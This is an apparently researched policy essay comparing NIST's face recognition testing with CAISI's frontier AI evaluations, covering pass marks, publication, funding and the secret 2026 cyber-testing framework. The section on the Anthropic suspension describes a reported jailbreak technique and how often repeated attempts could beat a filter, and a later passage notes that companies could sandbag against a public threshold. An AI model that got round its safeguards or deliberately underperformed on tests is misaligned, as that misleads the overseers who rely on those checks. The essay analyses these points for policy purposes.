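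### What NIST publishes

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) states, "Anonymous participation will not be permitted." Developers also agree not to file claims against the program's sponsors, staff or contractors, which makes it hard to sue over a bad score.

Whenever a new algorithm completes a test, NIST reissues the report with the new results alongside the older ones. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that this lets readers compare algorithms submitted a year apart. NIST gives error rates for whole datasets, particular groups of people and each type of image, along with speed and memory use. It may also report that a program was too slow to finish.

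The main results page is less complete than the reports. Under the 2019 rules, it lists only each developer's two latest algorithms, and NIST doesn't normally run older ones on new photographs. A newer algorithm can be worse than the one it replaces, so a developer's best algorithm may appear only in the archive.

NIST does not approve or certify any of these products or say what error rate is good enough. Companies may advertise their results if they add that the results "do not constitute an endorsement of any particular system, product, service, or company". A good result doesn't entitle a company to government business, since NIST has no duty to favor participants in future contracts.

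### Who sets the pass marks

Others set pass marks for NIST's tests. Virginia's legislature did so in 2022, when it let police use face recognition under certain conditions. The state can approve only software that NIST has tested, and the algorithm must have shown "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more NIST datasets relevant to its use. It must also perform about equally well across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, but the law gives no number for that.

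Virginia's required true positive rate of 98% means that the software can miss the right person at most 2% of the time. The law doesn't specify a false match rate, and a program can miss fewer people by accepting weaker matches. Whether an algorithm passes can therefore depend on which of NIST's figures the state uses. In NIST's 2018 tests with 12 million people in the database, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45% of searches, so it would have passed. On the same database, with a strict threshold for accepting a match, three of the leading algorithms missed the right person in more than 10% of searches and would have failed.

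The flaw is in the law, not in NIST's measurements. If 98% turns out to be the wrong figure, or needs to be paired with a false match rate, the legislature can amend the law without NIST changing its test.

NIST does set a pass mark for the fingerprint software used with federal identity cards. Employees and contractors carry these cards, which store a fingerprint template, in this case a list of the points where the ridges end or split. One company's software may create the template when an agency issues the card, and another company's may have to match it to a finger at a different agency's door. A NIST test called MINEX III (the Minutiae Interoperability Exchange) measures whether such products work together. NIST's specification for the cards sets accuracy limits, and MINEX III results determine which products comply.

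A pass mark makes sense here because the cards have one purpose and the government is the only customer. It also protects agencies from each other's choices. If one agency buys software that makes poor templates, its employees will have trouble at every other agency's doors. By contrast, a police department that buys a poor face recognition program doesn't make other departments' programs worse.

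### The case for measurement without judgment

Users need different things from the same software. Suppose NIST tests two algorithms and gets these false non-match rates:

| | At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 | At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.2% | 5% |
| Algorithm B | 0.4% | 1% |

A phone maker would choose A, because 1 in 10,000 is strict enough for a phone and A rejects the owner less often. An agency comparing travelers with a long list of suspects needs the stricter setting, where B is much better. If NIST allowed only algorithms with a false non-match rate below 0.3% at the 1 in 10,000 setting, it would exclude B, the algorithm the agency needs.

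Leaving out the pass mark also encourages companies to submit their software. Participation is voluntary, and a company with a mediocre algorithm can enter knowing it might still find customers who care about price or speed. If a bad result could keep it out of the market, it might not enter, and NIST would learn less about the products people buy. NIST would also have to defend the pass mark against every company that fell just short of it.

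This argument partly applies to frontier models. Companies voluntarily give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and they might be less willing to if CAISI could block a release. Companies seem to value CAISI as it is. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI was among those that urged the administration in June to preserve CAISI's power. The companies may simply prefer CAISI to the security agencies that might replace it.

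### When no buyer stands between the model and the victim

Publishing error rates protects people only if buyers use them to avoid inaccurate products. This already works imperfectly for face recognition, because the people police wrongly arrest did not choose the software. But police departments have their own reasons to avoid false matches, which waste detectives' time and lead to lawsuits, and a city council can cancel the contract.

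The person choosing a dangerous AI model may be an attacker. A criminal who reads a table of cyberattack scores will want the model at the top. His victims may never have used an AI model, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a different one. Publishing the scores can still help them by warning security teams what to expect, but it doesn't keep the criminal from getting the model.

The harm may also be impossible to undo. A bad result published after release is still of some use for a hosted model, because the company can switch the model off within hours of learning that it is dangerous, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. This makes the case for a binding test before release much stronger for open-weight models. However, the most capable of these come from Chinese companies, and an American pass mark could not stop those companies from releasing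 them.

The economic argument for a pass mark can be put as a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that releasing a model now, instead of after more work, causes a disaster, $H$ the cost of the disaster and $D$ the cost of the delay. A government should hold the model back if

$$pH > D.$$

If a delay costs \$100 million and a disaster would cost \$100 billion, the government should hold the model back whenever $p$, the chance of disaster, is above 0.1%, because the disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the delay.

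But tests of frontier models can't measure probabilities that small. Suppose, generously, that a model's success rate in a simulated attack equals the chance of a disaster. If the model fails ten times out of ten, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 26%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. Even then, a better harness might bring out an ability the test missed.

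So a pass mark would be most valuable for the dangers that evaluators measure least well. A government that approved every model that failed a simulated attack would give the public much more assurance than the test supports. It could instead treat a model's success as a reason to require safeguards, without treating failure as proof of safety.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several AI companies already use their test results this way. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ways of causing such harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical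 model also needs them during development.

A threshold that triggers safeguards is more flexible than a pass mark, because a model that reaches it can still be released. GPT-5.6 reached High in two areas, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. The threshold also gives the test result a consequence, whereas buyers decide what to do with an FRTE result.

The weakness is that OpenAI writes the definitions, chooses the tests and decides whether a model has crossed the line. It can also change the rules. The 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable, because one company's restraint may not prevent the harm, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

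The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk and commit to going ahead only if a model meets them. In this case, though, the EU AI Office has legal powers over the companies.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. At the recent pace, the lead among frontier models will change about eight more times before then. The public can't see whether a company ran the tests it promised and had its safeguards ready on time, but an outside auditor can find out. If the auditor only compares the company's conduct with the company's own policy, though, a company with a lax policy can pass easily. In MINEX III, by contrast, the companies that make fingerprint software don't write the accuracy limits.

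### CAISI's public comparisons

Until June 2026, CAISI published some results that named the developers. NIST announced the first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025. NIST later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber, programming, science and mathematics questions. It also compared models by a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

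The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in May 2026. NIST gives these scores, among others, with each model at a high reasoning setting:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
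| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined estimate of ability | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI computed the last row with item response theory, which exam boards use to link different tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that gap, and also that CAISI considered DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

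The single figure of eight months leaves out a lot of variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on FrontierScience, but much worse in cyber and on PortBench. A user who wants help with mathematics and one who wants an automated programmer would draw very different conclusions from this table. That is a good reason to publish the whole table, as NIST did.

DeepSeek's model also trailed GPT-5.5 by different margins on the two programming tests. It was 7 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, a public test with known contamination and faulty questions, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built itself. PortBench may simply be harder, but the difference is what one would expect if the public test overstates the ability of weaker models.

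These reports name developers and give scores for each test, as FRTE's do, but CAISI has not published most of its more than 40 evaluations. NIST has to publish every face recognition result it obtains, so it can't select the flattering or embarrassing ones. FRTE also lists Chinese, Russian and American companies in the same tables without measuring how far one country is behind another. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited it as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. NIST leaves that kind of conclusion to readers of its face recognition reports.

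### The halt to public reports

The first sign of a change came in May, when the Commerce Department's announcement of its testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft disappeared from the department's website. The department had made the announcement on May 5, and Reuters found that it was gone by May 11. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take it down.

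On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order that set up classified testing of models' cyber capabilities. The following week, the Journal reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies but did not publish reports. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

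The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. This is slightly too broad. CAISI joined the NSA and CISA in publishing guidance on control incidents in October, and NIST published the draft guidance on uplift studies on November 24. NIST also published scores from AITE in August, but those came from a different division and covered one anonymous model.

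At least two evaluations, both of Chinese models, also became known after the halt. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, and assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities with the British institute. Either the halt had exceptions for Chinese models, or it took full effect only later. CAISI does not seem to have published any assessment of a new American model since June, though it had agreements to test them. In late 2024, it published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, done jointly with the British institute.

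CAISI now publishes advice on how to test models but hardly any results. Other evaluators can use the advice, but it doesn't help a company decide which model to trust with its network.

### The order against two Anthropic models

In the same month, the government took its strongest action so far against released models. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The two products share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

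The government used an export control, which it normally applies to goods, software and technical data leaving the country. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that this fits a hosted model awkwardly, because it is unclear whether the export is the parameters, the answers or the ability to use the service. The letter has never become public.

No public evidence suggests that a government test led to the order. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials acted after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on an Amazon researcher's discovery of a jailbreak for Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and this one might help somebody carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Statement on the US government directive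 to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

In the same statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic says the government's evidence was verbal and the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It claims that other public models, including GPT-5.5, can do the same. Hoefer reports that one security researcher who saw the work also rejected the word "jailbreak" and called the work defensive research. A separate report, which relied on a single source, suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

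Government testers examined Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the British institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and that none of them found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. The US government has not published its testers' findings, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account.

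If CAISI had given the same code to Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and a few other models and published the number of flaws each one found, readers could have seen whether Fable 5 was unusual. That would have tested Anthropic's main claim in the dispute, though it wouldn't have shown whether the risk was acceptable.

On June 26 the department let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Government testing did play a part by then. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic also says that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

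That figure is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's monitoring might catch them first, and real attempts are probably not independent, since a filter that blocks one request will often block similar ones. But the published figure doesn't show how many attempts a determined attacker would need.

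Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. NIST avoids the word "approve" in its face recognition reports. The department in effect applied a pass mark, but nobody outside the talks knows what it was or whether it would apply to another company's model. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* adds that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments. It also reports that OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

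Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If they publish it, the next dispute could at least start from an agreed measure, though the scale will be used to judge the same companies that wrote it.

### The secret framework

The June executive order told officials to produce a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the government invites companies to take part but can't compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House met its August 1 deadline but kept the text secret. It also declined to say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The testing metrics and the starting date were secret too (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework,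 keeps details under wraps*).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The group supports rigorous testing, but fears that an administration with a record of pressuring companies could use a secret process to reward or punish them.

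On October 30 the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of 30 records, which come to 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
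| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release | 46 | June 25 to September 17 |

The government was already clearing partners in late June, about five weeks before it finished the framework. Covered models are those that meet the classified cyber standard, so at least one model had apparently met it by then. The index does not identify the model or the partners. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

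The government has real reasons for secrecy. It argues that disclosing the framework could gravely damage national security, and that companies drew the lists of trusted partners from their own customer lists and supplied them in confidence. Such a list would show foreign hackers which organizations have early access to the most capable models, and perhaps which to break into. Publishing the test tasks could reveal which attacks the government worries about and let the tasks leak into models' training data. A public threshold would also help a company sandbag by training its model to score just below it.

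These are strong reasons to keep the test tasks, the exact threshold and the partners' names secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the rest. NIST protects its photographs just as carefully, and still publishes its rules, scoring formulas and the name of every participant. The government could disclose who decides, what kinds of harm the tests cover, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal, without helping an attacker much. It could also publish how many models it has reviewed and how many met the standard.

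The White House's position has shifted. In September, TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quoted a spokesperson arguing that the administration had no duty to broadcast information just because it was unclassified. In October, the government withheld the whole framework, partly on national security grounds, and claimed it could not separate out any part for release.

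Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can point out a weak rule in a published test plan, as they can with Virginia's 98%, but nobody outside a few agencies can check the classified standard. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the evaluation standards. These centers already hold defense contracts and have secure facilities, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Somebody other than the NSA would then have checked the standard, but reviews that companies already want to shorten would take longer, and the public still wouldn't see any scores.

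## Legal mandate, money and independence

NIST has tested face recognition software under five presidents. CAISI had been open for about two and a half years when White House officials stopped its model reports. Both programs are part of NIST, so the difference must come from their legal mandates, their funding, and who wants the results.

### What Congress told NIST to do

According to NIST, the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, required the agency to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies. The text of the Act, given in Justia's *Technology standard to confirm identity* (2020), is narrower. It orders the Attorney General and the Secretary of State to develop and certify, through NIST, a standard for verifying the identity of people who apply for US visas or arrive with one. In 2002 Congress shortened the deadline for the standard from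 two years to 15 months. NIST couldn't recommend a technology without knowing how often it failed, so it ran tests. In its report to Congress, NIST recommended using fingerprints and face recognition together.

The Act gave the tests a purpose, but it isn't the only reason they have run for 25 years. FRVT 2000 came before the Act, and the task the Act set had a deadline. The CHIPS and Science Act gave NIST a much clearer order in August 2022. According to the text on FindLaw, NIST "shall carry out a test program" for biometrics vendors, test regularly for accuracy and bias, and produce reports for a general audience. By then NIST had been running its continuous test for five years.

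Congress told NIST to develop a way of testing cloud-based biometric software in NIST's own facilities, which is close to the problem CAISI has with models on company servers. It also told NIST to set up procedures that give priority to developers headquartered in the United States, so even the face program has some industrial policy in its mandate.

### The agencies and buyers behind the face program

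The program has lasted mainly because others need its results. *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, the January 2020 testimony to a House committee by Chuck Romine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, lists agencies that take NIST's advice on face recognition. They include the FBI, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. CBP also had NIST test the matching system it uses at airports, according to Biometric Update's *NIST rolls up its sleeves to test facial recognition*.

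Some of these agencies also help pay for the tests. NIST says that IARPA supported part of the 2024 video test, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supported part of the 2018 search report, according to American Security Today's *NIST Shows 20x Advance in Face Recognition Software's Capabilities*. An agency that pays for tests of software it may buy has good reason to want accurate results, because an inflated score could lead it to buy a bad product.

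NIST does not seem to publish the program's cost or staff size. The closest thing to a staffing figure is in *Best Educational Effort*, an award citation from AFCEA, an association for defense communications professionals. It names three managers, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, at a time when the program had tested well over 600 algorithms from more than 150 developers. Others presumably help run the computers, but the team is still small for a worldwide service. It can be small because developers prepare and check their own software, and NIST's computers do the scoring.

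Low costs make it easier for NIST to offer free entry, which lets a buyer ask every bidder for a NIST result without shutting out small or foreign companies. Biometric Update describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and says some buyers explicitly require it. A vendor that stays out of a voluntary test therefore has to explain its absence to customers. The industry has also lobbied for the program. Biometric Update's *SIA urges more support for NIST biometrics tests* reports that the Security Industry Association, a trade group, wrote to congressional leaders in 2022 about two competition bills, parts of which later became the CHIPS and Science Act.

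Sponsors can also put pressure on a tester. The best evidence that they haven't silenced NIST is its 2019 study of demographic differences, which used photographs from the State Department, DHS and the FBI. In one-to-one tests, Romine told the committee, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In searches, most algorithms produced more false matches for women and African Americans, especially African American women. NIST published these findings, which were awkward for agencies that use the technology, and explained them to Congress within a month. This doesn't show whether sponsors influence which tests NIST runs.

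### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI has no statute of its own. It began under a 2023 executive order from President Biden, which President Trump repealed within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The office survived, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

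CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has two years to spend a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and Transformer counts half of it to reach a total of about $15 million.

ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark cost nearly $360,000 at list prices, or 3.6% of CAISI's annual appropriation. Developers may let CAISI use their models for free, but then the office depends on favors from the companies it tests. CAISI also has to compete with those companies for staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

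The British institute has far more money than CAISI and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which would be just under $90 million if CAISI has $15 million including the loan, so the two figures nearly agree.

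The British institute has more money than CAISI but, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory authority over companies. Its influence comes from its work and its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the British institute found more, but companies choose what to publish, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form.

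CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since, so he is in charge of both the face recognition tests and CAISI. Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight* reports that senators at his confirmation hearing paid close attention to NIST's role in evaluating face recognition.

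### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarizes a report by The Information. The three would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

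In November two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

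Events in June support both views. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers. An evaluator with a place in those discussions might have had more influence. But Cairncross, one of the two officials CAISI's staff would report to, was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing.

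Britain's experience suggests that an evaluator close to political power can still publish unwelcome findings. The AI Security Institute moved into the Cabinet Office in July 2026 and has since published an account of how agents in its own cyber exercise attacked real organizations. The obvious way for CAISI to show similar independence is to publish an unfavorable assessment of a new American model, which it had not done by November. This is harder for CAISI than for the face recognition team, because in 2025 Lutnick also directed CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

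### What could make developers want a test result

Buyers give face recognition companies a reason to want a NIST result. Frontier AI companies need a comparable reason to submit their models and to accept that the evaluator will publish the scores.

Federal purchasing rules would come closest to copying the face recognition approach. Agencies could refuse to buy any model without a recent, public government test result, as many buyers of face recognition software already do. Such a rule would work best for failures that hurt the buyer. An evaluator who checks only whether an AI agent booked the correct flight can miss a serious mistake it made on the way, says Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An agency would want to know about such mistakes before giving an agent access to its records.

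The rule would do less about dangerous knowledge, because the harm would mostly fall on people other than the buyer. Frontier AI companies also have many more private customers than face recognition companies had in the decades when, as Romine says, biometrics mainly served homeland security and law enforcement, so a company could decide to do without federal contracts.

Insurers might create a similar demand if customers wanted cover against damage by AI agents. They could gather claims data on small, frequent losses, such as deleted files, and offer lower premiums for models that tested well. They would have less reason to reward testing for rare disasters, because policies limit the payout. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing \$100 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most \$1 billion. The expected damage is \$100 million a year, but the insurer's expected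 payout is only \$1 million. A test showing that the risk was half as large would save the insured company about \$500,000 a year in premiums, not much more than the cost of ARC Prize's twelve runs.

State law could give tests more force. Virginia made police use of face recognition depend on NIST's results, which it could do only because NIST publishes them. No state can base a rule on CAISI scores that stay secret. Congress may also take over the subject from the states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most capable models to submit to review by independent verification organizations. The lawmakers behind it also wrote a package that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

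Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would make the government itself the reviewer. Introduced on November 10, it would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Deployment would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations, whereas the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. A company could still go ahead if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, so a shortage of reviewers could let models through before their reviews were finished.

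The House Science Committee has approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and provide \$20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to \$100 million, and he offered and then withdrew an amendment for that amount. By mid-September, none of the AI bills the committee had approved had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their AI policy as still unclear.

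Companies may also want an outside check for their own reasons. In June OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities in a policy blueprint, Hindustan Times reports. A favorable report from a neutral office helps a company whose rivals or regulators call its model dangerous. Anthropic was in that position the same month and had no public government result to point to. But a company wants a check most when it expects to do well. The outside firms that Anthropic and OpenAI now promote can't correct for this, because the companies can limit their access or stop using them, Associated Press notes. In face recognition, NIST corrects for it by not allowing withdrawal, so a company has to commit before it sees its score. CAISI could ask for a similar promise in its agreements, covering every model a company releases in a given year.

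### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The October 2026 proposals from the Federation of American Scientists respond to the NSA director's role in both writing the standard for the classified cyber tests and judging against it. NIST has a small part in the tests. According to the think tank IAPS, the order only has officials consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, on the process and the threshold.

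The first proposal would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers to assess the evaluation standards. The federation compares this to the FedRAMP program, in which outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use and the government makes the final decision.

The centers don't depend on AI companies for money, but their independence from the government is more doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each center must have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsoring agency. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center that depends on the department would be reviewing the work of one of its sponsor's agencies. Reviewers could still catch technical mistakes, the federation's main concern, but they might be slower to say that a threshold was unreasonable.

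The face program's record suggests having one agency measure and another decide, rather than adding a reviewer to the NSA's standard. Like the NSA, NIST writes and scores its own tests, but this has caused little trouble because it works in public and leaves others to act on the results. In the cyber process, the NSA's measurement leads directly to a request for government access.

The second proposal fits NIST's experience much better. NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to the most capable models. The criteria would depend on what an organization does, so a power company could qualify by showing that it defends part of the electric grid. NIST has long written technical requirements for other agencies to apply, as it does for federal identity cards. A company that the government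 turned down could also cite the published criteria in an appeal. But outsiders couldn't check whether the government follows the criteria as long as the list of partners stays secret.
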